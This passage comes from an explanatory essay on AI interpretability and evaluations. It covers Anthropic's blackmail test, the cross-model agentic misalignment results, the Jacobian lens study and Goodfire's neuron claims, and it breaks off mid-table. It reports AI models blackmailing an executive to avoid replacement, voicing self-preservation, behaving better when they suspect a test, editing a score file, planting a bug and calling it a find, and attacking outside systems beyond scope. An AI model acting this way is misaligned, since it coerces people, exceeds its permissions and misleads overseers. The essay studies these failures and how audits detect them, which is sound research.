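Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) covered the story on 23 May and called the emails fictional. Fortune (2025) reported the same day that the testers had prompted the model to think about the long term.

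### "None of the AI companies dispute this"

On 9 June, Axios cited the test in its regular column *Behind the Curtain* as evidence for a broader claim. The column opens by saying that the "wildest, scariest, indisputable truth" about large language models is that the companies building them "don't know exactly why or how ...". Axios added that no AI company disputed this. As support it quoted Altman's admission in Geneva, Amodei's essay, a statement from Anthropic and an explanation that ChatGPT had written and a person at OpenAI had checked. It also wrote that Anthropic "doesn't know why its machine went rogue and malicious" in the blackmail test.

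The general claim was accurate if "why" means the internal steps that produce an output. Axios was also right about the companies, because Casado, who had claimed that the industry had solved the problem, represented an investor.

Axios was less careful about the test itself. It mentioned that the emails were fictional and that such testing was responsible, but it left out the instruction about goals and did not say that the testers had removed the alternatives to blackmail. Readers could easily conclude that the model had resorted to blackmail unprompted.

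The same system card also gives causes for other strange behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes acted like the deceptive AI in a published research paper, and Anthropic thought it had probably learned to do so from the paper's transcripts, which were in its training data. Early versions also complied with requests to plan terrorist attacks, which Anthropic fixed partly by restoring a training dataset that someone had accidentally left out. Anthropic needed training records to find these causes, but it did not need a map of the network.

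The section on blackmail contains no comparable explanation, and Axios was right that Anthropic lacked one. A year later, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* confirmed that it had not been clear where the behaviour came from.

Axios complained that Washington was doing nothing to police AI companies, and that the House of Representatives had just passed language that would bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Anthropic also wanted to reach policymakers. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes a member of its alignment-science team telling the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers" and that the results should be "visceral enough to land with people". That purpose helps to explain why the scenario included an affair and a deadline. It doesn't make the result false, but it is a reason to check the test's conditions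 before interpreting the percentage.

### Salvaggio's reply

Eight days after the column, Salvaggio answered it in Tech Policy Press. He wrote that the testers had "set the stage for drama" and that it was unsurprising that 84 per cent of the outputs described blackmail when the prompt left only one other option. In his view the model wrote text that suited the scenario, as it would if someone had asked it for a story, and did not weigh right and wrong.

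Salvaggio compared the case with another Anthropic test, in which Claude processed records from the trial of an imaginary drug called Zenavex. Researchers had told it to "act boldly in service of your values" and to follow its conscience. Claude wrote emails to the government and to the news organisation ProPublica alleging that the trial's researchers had covered up patients' deaths. He saw no mystery in the same model behaving like a villain in one test and a whistleblower in the other, because each prompt called for the text that followed.

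Salvaggio accepts that it is opaque how training on vast amounts of text produces the particular correlations stored in the weights. He therefore grants that Amodei "is speaking accurately" about the inner workings of neural networks, and he calls interpretability a real and fascinating field. He objects to looser uses of the term, which he thinks surround AI with a useful mystique. When the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel asked why the universe is organised so that enough computing power and data produce intelligence, Amodei answered that "we still don't know". Salvaggio objects that the question assumed something that had not happened.

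Salvaggio argues that interpretability is different from transparency, which is a matter of company policy. A transparent company would publish its training data, the criteria it used to select that data, its system prompts, and any changes it makes to a user's input or the model's output. He recalls that campaigners who complained of black boxes years earlier meant company secrecy, for example about the data banks used to automate loan decisions.

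By that standard, Anthropic did well in describing the scenario and later releasing the code, but badly in disclosing the training data. The system card attributes the model's abilities to a "proprietary mix" of internet text and non-public data, which Willison called "the expected vague description". If the blackmail came from patterns in the training text, as Salvaggio argues, outsiders would need the information Anthropic withheld to check his explanation. This is the best argument in his essay, though he doesn't apply it to the blackmail test.

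His explanation is weaker. A good explanation of a behaviour shows what would have happened under other conditions. Claude could have accepted its replacement with a polite farewell, and that too would have been text suited to a scenario about an office assistant. "It writes likely text" describes how every output arises, so it doesn't show why blackmail was so much more likely here. Salvaggio's account does make one testable prediction, that a different prompt should produce a different result.

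### The same prompt, sixteen models

Anthropic tested this the same month. In the experiments reported in *Agentic Misalignment*, 16 models from several companies played "Alex", an AI that monitors email at a firm called Summit Bridge. The emails revealed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and would wipe Alex at five that afternoon. They also implied that colleagues had failed to change his mind, that the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and that his likely successors agreed with him.

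The researchers varied two things. In some runs the model faced replacement, and in others the emails stated clearly that it did not. In some runs the system prompt gave it a goal, such as serving American interests, which clashed with the company's new direction. They ran each model 100 times per condition. The rates of blackmail for seven of the models were:

| Model | Replacement and clashing goal | Replacement only |
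|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0 | about 0 |

When there was neither a threat nor a conflicting goal, no model blackmailed anyone, even though the emails about the affair were still there. This supports Salvaggio's point that the behaviour depended on the scenario. He also wrote that the companies train on the same data and that this "leads to the same outcomes", but the same prompt produced blackmail in 96 out of 100 runs from one model and in none from another. All of these models predict text, so the difference must come from how their makers built and trained them.

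The table does not rank the models by how dangerous they are, because the researchers had tuned the prompts against two Claude models until those misbehaved. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes one of the researchers, Aengus Lynch, as saying that this took "hundreds of prompts" and that he was shocked when the results carried over to other companies' models. A small addition to the prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's blackmail rate from about zero to 12 per cent, so a determined search might have found a prompt that made it blackmail as often as the original made Claude.

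In another experiment, the researchers added an explicit order not to use personal affairs as leverage, and the blackmail rate for Claude Opus 4 fell from 96 to 37 per cent. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that the model simply followed the prompt, because in more than a third of runs it wrote text that its instructions forbade.

The researchers also told Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. In 500 runs, it wrote that the situation was real 21.4 per cent of the time and a test 64.8 per cent of the time, and in the rest it did not commit to either. It blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the "real" runs (about 59 of 107) and 6.5 per cent of the "test" runs (about 21 of 324).

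The model may behave better when it expects examiners, in which case tests understate the danger. But the model produced the two labels itself, rather than having researchers assign them at random, and whatever led it to write "real" may also have made blackmail more likely. Anthropic added that written reasoning may not match the computation behind it, so it could not be sure of any of these conclusions. The result also does not favour Salvaggio's comparison with storytelling. If Claude had been writing a thriller, one might expect more blackmail when it wrote that the scene was artificial. His defenders could reply that good behaviour is the likely continuation once an AI has said it is taking a test. That may be true, but if the comparison fits both patterns, it does not predict which one will occur.

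Anthropic did not determine the cause. In some runs the models wrote that self-preservation was critical. In others they wrote that their shutdown would harm the company, or that the emails might be wrong in claiming the new system had the same priorities. The researchers suspected a combination of causes. They also acknowledged that they had placed all the important facts close together, which may have made the models more likely to use everything they had been given.

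A later experiment, *Thought Branches* (2025), cast doubt on the most popular explanation, that the model was trying to save itself. Researchers removed particular sentences from the reasoning that models write before they act, then had the models continue from that point many times. Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to get rid of, since the models stopped producing them after one to four attempts. Removing them hardly affected the decision. The effect was equivalent to shifting a 50 per cent probability by only two to four percentage points. Recognising that the affair gave leverage, and planning how to use it, seemed to matter more. Many models still resorted to blackmail more often when the emails threatened them with replacement, but apparently not because of their sentences about self-preservation.

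### Where the behaviour came from

In May 2026 Anthropic published its own answer in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which started from three possibilities. Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have rewarded such behaviour by mistake. The behaviour might have carried over from other training, such as training for skills. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned from the text it was first trained on.

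Anthropic's researchers now think the blackmail was largely due to a gap in the safety training for the Claude 4 models. That training consisted almost entirely of chats, with hardly any examples of a model working on its own with tools such as an email account. They propose that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI usually go.

Several experiments support this. When the team repeated a reduced version of the later training stages on a smaller model, misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, whereas it should have risen if those stages were the source. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage cancer research when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude, as if its safety training were tied to the Claude character. When the team trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants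 Claude to follow, along with invented stories unrelated to blackmail in which an AI behaves well, its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

The last result shows that stories can change the behaviour, but not that stories caused it. Kutasov and colleagues think the model most likely learned its expectations from science fiction. A direct test would be to train a model without such fiction and compare it with the original, but that would be expensive, and they do not describe doing it. The explanation also covers only Anthropic's models. It may apply to Gemini or GPT-4.1, but only Google and OpenAI have the training records to check.

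Still, this account resembles Salvaggio's more than it resembles the story of a machine that "went rogue". It adds a reason why one model is more prone to such stories than another, and a way to change that. The team first trained Claude on examples in which it resisted temptations very similar to those in the test, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Rewriting the examples so that Claude also explained its values reduced it to 3 per cent. Three million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises a user facing a moral dilemma worked as well as about 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test.

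The Next Web (2026) pointed out that the behaviour is no less harmful if the story-based explanation is right and the AI is "only role-playing". An agent that can send email can send a real threat, whatever inspired it. The explanation matters because developers can use it to decide which training to change.

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 and the larger Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on near-copies of the test, and Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. The later models weren't trained on near-copies, so their zeros are better evidence that the training generalised.

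### What a look inside added

Anthropic had by now explained much of the behaviour through ordinary experiments that did not require identifying a feature or tracing a circuit. It changed the prompt and counted the outputs to see what the models tended to do, and outsiders could repeat this with the published code. It also changed the training data and counted again, and the results pointed to how it had built the models and what it had trained them on. Only Anthropic could run these training experiments, and outsiders had to wait a year for the results.

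Anthropic's interpretability team had examined the internal steps in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), published about a month before the account by Kutasov and colleagues. The team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each one. The researchers then ran the blackmail test on an early, unreleased version of the model. The "desperate" pattern became strongly active as the model wrote about how few minutes remained and settled on blackmail, and it subsided when the model went back to routine emails.

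To test whether the pattern contributed to the decision, the team changed its strength. Before the change, this version of the model blackmailed in 22 per cent of runs. Turning up "desperate" raised the rate, and turning up "calm" lowered it. Turning up "anger" moderately also raised it, but turning it up a lot led the model to expose the affair to the whole company, so it lost its leverage. Anthropic stresses that none of this shows that the model feels anything.

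This partly explains which internal steps produced the blackmail. It shows that the pattern can influence the decision, but not how much of the original 22 per cent was due to the pattern. It also leaves out most of the steps between reading the emails and sending the threat.

A second method raised doubts about the newer models' zero scores. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a tool that turns a model's internal activity into English sentences. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 refused to blackmail Kyle, gave ethical reasons and never mentioned a test, but the tool's description of its internal activity included the phrase "safety evaluation context". The newer models may behave well because they recognise that they are being tested.

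This is probably not the whole explanation, because in the 2025 test Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed in 6.5 per cent of the runs that it had labelled a test. But Opus 4 is an older model, and newer ones may recognise tests more reliably. The tool's sentences can also be wrong. Anthropic warns that the tool sometimes invents details about the text a model has read, which are easy to check, and may also invent details about the model's reasoning, which are much harder to check.

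Nobody has ruled the behaviour out. Kutasov and colleagues write that their audits cannot exclude situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for scenarios, also simulated, that would produce new failures in models from six companies. Some models secretly altered code or helped a user conceal fraud.

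They also mention a case outside the laboratory. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts, rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published an article attacking him to make him reverse the decision. In June 2025 Anthropic had written that it knew of no instance of such behaviour in real use.

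## 2026: laboratories announce new tools and warn that audits are falling behind

Anthropic had been unable to say how much its newer models' success on the blackmail test depended on recognising it as a test. In July 2026 the company published a method that bears on this question by listing words a model is disposed to produce but has not written. On 1 September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that alignment auditing was "starting to get really hard". Axios quoted him that week in a column about companies racing to understand their own products.

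Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) present the method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Wes Gurnee and Jack Lindsey had also worked on the Dallas trace. The new tool takes far fewer resources to use than the method used for that trace, but it shows less.

### Reading a middle layer

After its last layer, a language model multiplies a token's vector by a fixed table of numbers to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. An older technique, the logit lens, applies the same table to the vectors in earlier layers. That works quite well near the end of the model, but further back it often produces gibberish, because the middle layers store information in a different form.

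Gurnee's team corrected for the difference by measuring slopes. For each layer, they calculated how much a tiny change in the middle vector would change the final vector, both at the same token and at all later ones. Mathematicians call a table of such slopes a Jacobian, so the team named the tool the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They averaged the slopes over 1,000 samples of ordinary text. Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is:

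J = average slope of the final vector with respect to the middle vector

word scores = (the model's own table) × J × (middle vector)

The averaging separates what a pattern of activity generally means from its use in one sentence. If a pattern raises the score for "spider" with a slope of 2 in one text and lowers it with a slope of −2 in another, the average is zero, and the lens does not link the pattern to the word. If the pattern raises the score in most texts, the average stays positive, and the lens lists "spider" even if the model never writes it.

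The team asked Claude Opus 4.5 to compute (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for example, and it answered 49. As they moved the lens up through the layers, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, and finally 49 in the last few layers. Neither 21 nor 42 appears in the prompt or the answer.

The team uses the term "J-space" for the patterns that the lens can match to words. More exactly, the J-space is the set of all vectors formed by adding a small number of single-word patterns, usually no more than 25, each with a positive weight.

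### Swapping a word the model has not written

A word on the list, like the result of a linear probe, might be only a by-product of the computation, so the researchers changed the patterns to see whether the output changed. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appeared on the list. They then replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, leaving everything else alone, and the answer changed from 8 to 6.

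Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap put the matching new answer first in 54 per cent of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animal took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the model's layers than swapping the number, so the model was probably using the animal before it had worked out the number. This is evidence against the objection that the swap works only because the "spider" pattern already contains a trace of "8".

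They also tested whether the part of a concept inside the J-space matters more than the rest. They built patterns for the unspoken steps without using the lens, then split each pattern into the part inside the J-space and the remainder. The J-space part usually accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent once the team stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers. This is the strongest evidence that the lens finds something the model depends on.

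Other tasks did not depend on it. The team showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French". The model then said the language was French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model was evidently using the language of the text in a way that the lens neither captured nor controlled.

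In a broader test, the team removed the ten most active word patterns at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. The model could still write fluently, classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions. In the most severe version of the test, its accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero. Its performance on school maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. The researchers take this to mean that a model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold internally.

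*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) includes a review by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had given up on the field's more ambitious aims the year before. Anthropic invited the reviews and showed him a draft, but he works for a competitor, and he and two junior researchers reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He was persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives a rough view of it.

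### Less than a tenth of the activity

The J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in a layer's activity. Much of the rest seems to be grammar and bookkeeping, so the figure doesn't mean that nine-tenths of a model's reasoning is hidden. The lens also works only in part of the model. Its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they just predict the next token.

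About 25 word patterns are active at a time, but many are near-synonyms or belong to one topic. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the J-space at any point, and one or two in any single layer.

Gurnee and colleagues are frank about the limits:

- The lens can name only concepts that have a single token in the vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words.
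- A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" gives no information about how the three are connected.
- Some lists make no sense to the researchers, who do not know whether the cause is noise or their own failure to recognise the content.
- They have not found out what brings a concept into the J-space in the first place.

The last item matters most for the fourth of the five questions, about which internal steps produced a given output. The lens can show that "spider" came between the prompt and "8", but not how the model got from webs to spiders. Nanda describes this as the difference between finding the variables in a computation and finding the algorithm.

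The Spanish passage is the more worrying result for safety work. A model can use a well-practised skill without involving the J-space, and the researchers acknowledge that the same might be true of a well-practised bad habit. They write that they "do not feel comfortable" claiming that watching the J-space is enough to monitor a model.

### The lens in an audit

The team ran the blackmail test on Sonnet 4.5 and examined the word lists produced before the model wrote anything. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared early in the prompt. "Leverage" and "scandal" appeared as the model processed the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" appeared as it processed the text about its shutdown.

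The researchers then suppressed 28 patterns for words and word fragments such as "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation", in six versions of the test with 30 runs each. Without this suppression, the model wrote in 71 per cent of runs that the situation was a test, and it never attempted blackmail. With it, the model wrote this in 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or 7 per cent. In the large majority of the altered runs it still refused, usually on ethical grounds. Recognising the test therefore seems to explain part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour, but Sonnet 4.5 is a special case because Anthropic had trained it on near-copies of the test.

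Nanda found the word lists persuasive but the intervention less so. Suppressing the pattern for "fictional" may only stop the model from writing the word, and the model may behave differently just because it has not written that it is in a test. He still expects some real effect, because the unaltered model never used blackmail, even in runs where it did not mention a test.

The lens was more useful as a source of ideas. During an audit of Opus 4.5, the auditor gave the model invented search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up progress in interpretability. When applied to the invented results, the lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model treated them as an attempt to manipulate it. Nanda wrote that he would not have thought of that explanation on first reading.

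Two experiments used models with planted flaws. One used the model trained to score highly with reward models that had odd preferences, such as chocolate in recipes. The lens listed "reward" and "bias" as the model began its answers, even to unrelated questions such as 17 times 23. It listed neither word for a model without the flaw.

The other model had first read invented documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then learned to cheat while training on such tasks. On ordinary coding requests the lens listed "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". But it had already listed those words after the model read the documents and before the model learned to cheat. At that stage the lens may have been detecting the subject of the documents more than a plan to deceive anyone.

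False alarms of this kind become a serious problem when auditors search large numbers of transcripts. Suppose that 100 transcripts in 100,000 contain deception, and that a tool flags 90 of them, along with 5 per cent of the transcripts that contain none. The tool would raise 4,995 false alarms, and fewer than 2 in 100 flagged transcripts would contain deception. Nanda expects many false positives from the lens, and would use it at the start of an investigation to suggest explanations to check with other methods.

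In the same study, the team trained Haiku 4.5 on what to write if interrupted during a task and asked to reflect on its principles. Afterwards, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared on the lists even when nobody interrupted, and the model's score on a test of dishonesty fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Suppressing the new patterns brought the score back to 0.22, so they did influence behaviour. But if developers can train words such as "honest" into a model's J-space, auditors will have to check, as this team did, that those words still affect what the model does.

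### "Thinking but not saying"

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced "a way to see what Claude is thinking but not saying", while calling the lens imperfect and acknowledging that many mysteries remained. The post is careful on the whole, but its examples make the method look more dependable than it is. In one, replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency all at once. The post does not mention the systematic test with countries, months, animals and numbers, in which such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It also describes "deleting the J-space entirely", although the researchers removed only the ten strongest patterns at each position.

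The press made the claim stronger. The Decoder's headline, *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable*, described a monologue, although the lens produces ranked lists of single words, not sentences. Au's *Inside AI's mind*, a column in a Hong Kong newspaper, placed the J-space in "roughly layers 38 to 92 in Claude". Those numbers are percentages of the model's depth, because Anthropic does not publish its models' layer counts. The blogger thezvi wrote in *No Space Like J-Space* that the work "feels like a major advance in our understanding of LLMs", which is a fair description.

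Much of the argument was about consciousness. The paper's title refers to a theory that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space that many parts of the brain can use. According to Bergmann's *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* (2026), both admirers and critics often took Anthropic to be claiming that its models are conscious. Anthropic had written that its experiments do not show that Claude can have experiences. Clubic's *Claude a développé en silence une structure que les neuroscientifiques connaissent bien* (2026) gave French readers the same warning and argued that the lens was first and foremost a safety tool, and only secondarily a philosophical metaphor.

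### The warnings of September

Hubinger's remark was consistent with the July announcement. He wrote that auditors would need new techniques, "e.g. interpretability-based", to keep up, so he was asking for more tools of the kind his colleagues had just published. The sentence Axios quoted does not explain why audits had become harder. One possible reason, suggested by the blackmail test, is that a model's good behaviour is hard to interpret when the model recognises that it is being tested.

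In September OpenAI stated that monitoring the written reasoning of its newest model had become less reliable. Investigators had depended on such reasoning that summer, after OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company, in July when they were supposed to be solving a benchmark. In notes quoted by Axios, one agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but argued for continuing because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. The outside investigators had so much material that they had to "heavily delegate" the analysis to AI agents they described as often unreliable.

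Tools such as the lens could partly make up for written reasoning if it becomes less informative. Nanda considers written reasoning very useful for now, because models need to write down intermediate steps on the hardest tasks. He expects larger models to do more of this work internally, which could hide the most important steps.

Axios' column of 4 September combined the two claims, as Amodei had the year before. It opened with the admission that the world's smartest minds "can't fully control their AI because they don't fully understand it", then turned to tools that might help. These included a set that Google DeepMind had released in December 2025, which Axios called the largest open set of interpretability tools so far. DeepMind described the tools as "a microscope" for looking inside models to see "what they're thinking about". That same month, Nanda explained his team's move away from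 reverse-engineering whole models.

Axios' account is broadly accurate, and more careful than its column on the blackmail test in June 2025, but some of its evidence concerns other matters. It quotes Sam Altman as writing that "no one fully understands the consequences" of AI becoming so capable. His remark is about AI's effects on the world, which a complete map of a model's circuits would not settle. Axios also claims that no industry had ever created whole divisions to understand its own products, but drug companies have long employed scientists to find out how medicines already on sale work.

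Earlier in the year, MIT Technology Review had named mechanistic interpretability a breakthrough technology of 2026 while telling readers that nobody really understands large language models. A New York Times Magazine article that spring also made both claims. Combining them makes sense as long as readers can tell how much the breakthrough covers. Calling a tool a microscope suggests that a researcher can point it at any part of the model and see what is there, but the lens shows only a few words at a time, from the middle layers, and misses anything that has no single-word name.

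### Anthropic's goal for 2027

By the autumn of 2026 Anthropic had not reached its goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

The first alignment assessment, in the system card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, hardly used interpretability. That September, researchers altered Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to study how recognising a test affected its behaviour. The July 2026 study applied the lens to cases from the audits of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In one, Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance but instead edited the file that held the score, while the lens listed "manipulation". In another, it failed to find a bug, planted one and presented it as a discovery.

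A reader of the transcripts could have found both of these deceptions without the lens. The lens added evidence about what was happening inside the model at the time, which helps an auditor distinguish deliberate deception from a mistake. But the goal requires tools that detect problems, including ones that leave no trace in the text. So far the planted flaws are the best evidence that the lens can do this, and Nanda cautions that planting a flaw tends to disturb a model's internals in ways that make the flaw easier to find.

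The word "reliably" is also hard to assess, because Gurnee and colleagues do not report how often the lens misses a problem or raises a false alarm across a representative set of models. They gave it to an automated auditing agent and compared it with other tools. By Nanda's account, it did moderately better than sparse autoencoders and in some settings about as well as natural language autoencoders, which turn internal activity into sentences. It did much worse at two tasks, including identifying reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score. Even this comparison is uncertain, because the researchers took their reference answers from natural language autoencoders, which sometimes invent details.

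Nanda still wants to build a lens for Google's Gemini models, and thinks such tools could become standard for auditors. He added that he would not be surprised if the lens failed to help in a given investigation, and that "basically no existing interpretability technique meets this bar".

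## Late 2026: Goodfire's claim that neural networks are already clean

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs because they found a model's neurons too confusing to read one at a time. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most of the confusion came from bad tools and badly designed early networks. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis, but he writes that "we can now understand most neurons in models up to trillions of parameters".

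People took notice partly because Cammarata was arguing against his own earlier work. In 2020 he co-wrote *Zoom In*, the paper that popularized the best-known tangled neuron. In 2023 he started the OpenAI project that tried to describe every neuron in a version of GPT-2 and failed with nearly all.

### Cat faces and car fronts

The famous neuron is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a 2023 introduction to the field for lay readers, quotes a description of it as "one neuron that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs".

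Superposition, the overlapping of concepts in a network with too few neurons to keep them separate, seemed to explain the mixture. Cammarata compares the supposed result to a knot. The network could have folded its concepts together in many almost equally good ways, so a researcher would learn almost nothing from finding that two of them share a neuron. On this view, researchers have to train a second model to untie the knot before they study the first. Goodfire once promoted that approach itself. The page for Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast with Goodfire's chief executive, advertises "breakthrough results in resolving superposition" with sparse autoencoders.

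Cammarata went back to the images that excite the neuron, spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might share, and decided it was a V shape. A cat's face tapers to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a snail's shell or a dobermann's face. Since a dobermann's face is also fairly pointed, the description may still need refining.

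*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, explains how the older tools misled people. Researchers used to have a program generate the image that excited a neuron most. InceptionV1's training photographs included many cats and dogs, so the program tended to add whiskers and fur even where a shape alone would excite the neuron. Cammarata's team kept the generated images closer to the way real photographs activate the network. They also looked at what pushes the neuron furthest in the opposite direction and found round things such as balls and wheels.

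This is better evidence than an interpretation of a picture grid, because "V shape" predicts which new images will excite the neuron and which will suppress it. "V shape" doesn't obviously cover the cat legs in the older description, though two legs can form a V. Cammarata first wrote that "it's not a cat and car neuron, it's a V-shape neuron". According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is what they have in common.

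*Zoom In* gave a second example, a circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread into a group of dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah interpreted this as the network storing the car feature in the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron reads that combination. After tracing the circuit and cutting parts of it, his team concluded that the "dog" neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera. Their output goes to separate circuits for cars and for dogs. He counts more than a hundred such pose neurons in InceptionV1, and knows of no other published circuit of the kind he and Olah thought they had found.

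### The project that explained 1.7 per cent

The theory that neurons are tangled came from work on vision models, and OpenAI's 2023 project seemed to confirm it for language models. GPT-4 wrote descriptions of neurons and scored each one by using it to predict the neuron's activity. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which covers all 307,200 neurons, reports about a thousand well-matched descriptions, or roughly a third of 1 per cent. Cammarata cites 1.7 per cent, which would be about 5,200 neurons, or five times as many. His figure comes from what he calls the project's "most generous measure".

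A low score could mean that the neuron was a jumble or that GPT-4 had described it badly. OpenAI mentioned both possibilities at the time. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, and a neuron might stand for a single concept that humans have no word for. OpenAI also found that the method worked poorly on larger models. Neurons also scored low in an Anthropic study the same year, on the one-layer toy model that it split into more than 4,000 features. A human rater scored neurons on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

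### Neurons that branch

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalisation". A neuron starts with one pattern and adds related ones during training, as a tree branch puts out smaller branches. His main example is a language-model neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who had not followed the neuron's training would see "iy" and "do it yourself" as unrelated triggers.

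In 高's example from vision, a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers also responds to other yellow things, round things, dogs standing in a field of flowers, and finally green broccoli.

Other neurons seem to respond to unrelated things because the tools used to study them miss the connection. One neuron fired on text about the Titanic and on other text that seemed unrelated, but in many of those other cases the next word was "boat". The tool had looked only at the words before the neuron fired. Another neuron, in a model Cammarata describes as frontier, fired on "pr", on apparently random strings in web addresses and on some Bengali. When he decoded the strings, he found words containing "pr".

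Superposition predicts that a network short of neurons will use the same neurons to represent unrelated things. Cammarata tested this by cutting an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. All ten neurons were reportedly readable, but each covered a broader range of features. One "curves and rings" neuron did the work of ten detectors for curves at different angles. When the team applied a sparse autoencoder, its features were several times broader than the neurons they were supposed to disentangle.

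The squeeze is a good experiment, but an early vision layer is an easy test of Cammarata's theory. Concepts can share a neuron safely only if they seldom occur together, and nearly every photograph contains curves at many angles. Rare facts about people and places, which language models store in large numbers, would be a harder test.

Recursive generalisation also has a weakness as an explanation, because enough small steps can connect almost anything to almost anything else, as the route from rapeseed to broccoli shows. In Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, the policy writer Dean Ball invented a neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, then revealed that Italy produces all of them. The example illustrates Cammarata's point well, but it also shows that a unifying story can feel satisfying whether or not the network uses it. Cammarata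 says he can now watch neurons grow during training, which is the right check, because a real branch should appear after the stem.

### What is left of superposition

Cammarata's evidence concerns neurons, not attention or the vectors that pass from block to block, which carry the results of every earlier step. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that something like superposition does occur in those vectors but not in the neurons. She writes that overlap everywhere would create too much interference, and that the vectors need compression much more than the neurons do. She also cites a Goodfire method that splits a network's weights into components. It found fewer active components in the neuron layers than there are neurons. If that count is right, the neuron layers don't need superposition to make room for them.

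She thinks Cammarata is right about neurons, but that the theory he rejects still stands elsewhere. The roughly 12 million working features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet describe the vectors between blocks, so a finding about neurons does not refute them. 高 suggests that such features may be mathematical artefacts of the autoencoder, but that claim goes well beyond what the ten-neuron experiment can support.

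Goodfire's technology chief, Dan Balsam, also expects to need more than one tool. In Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he describes the neuron layers as already fairly sparse and tractable, and predicts separate tools for the vectors and for attention.

### Four percentages

Four figures for the share of understandable neurons went round in October, and each counts something different:

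| Figure | Counted out of | What it took to count |
|---|---|---|
| about 1.7% | all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, in 2023 | GPT-4's description matched the neuron's activity, by the most generous measure |
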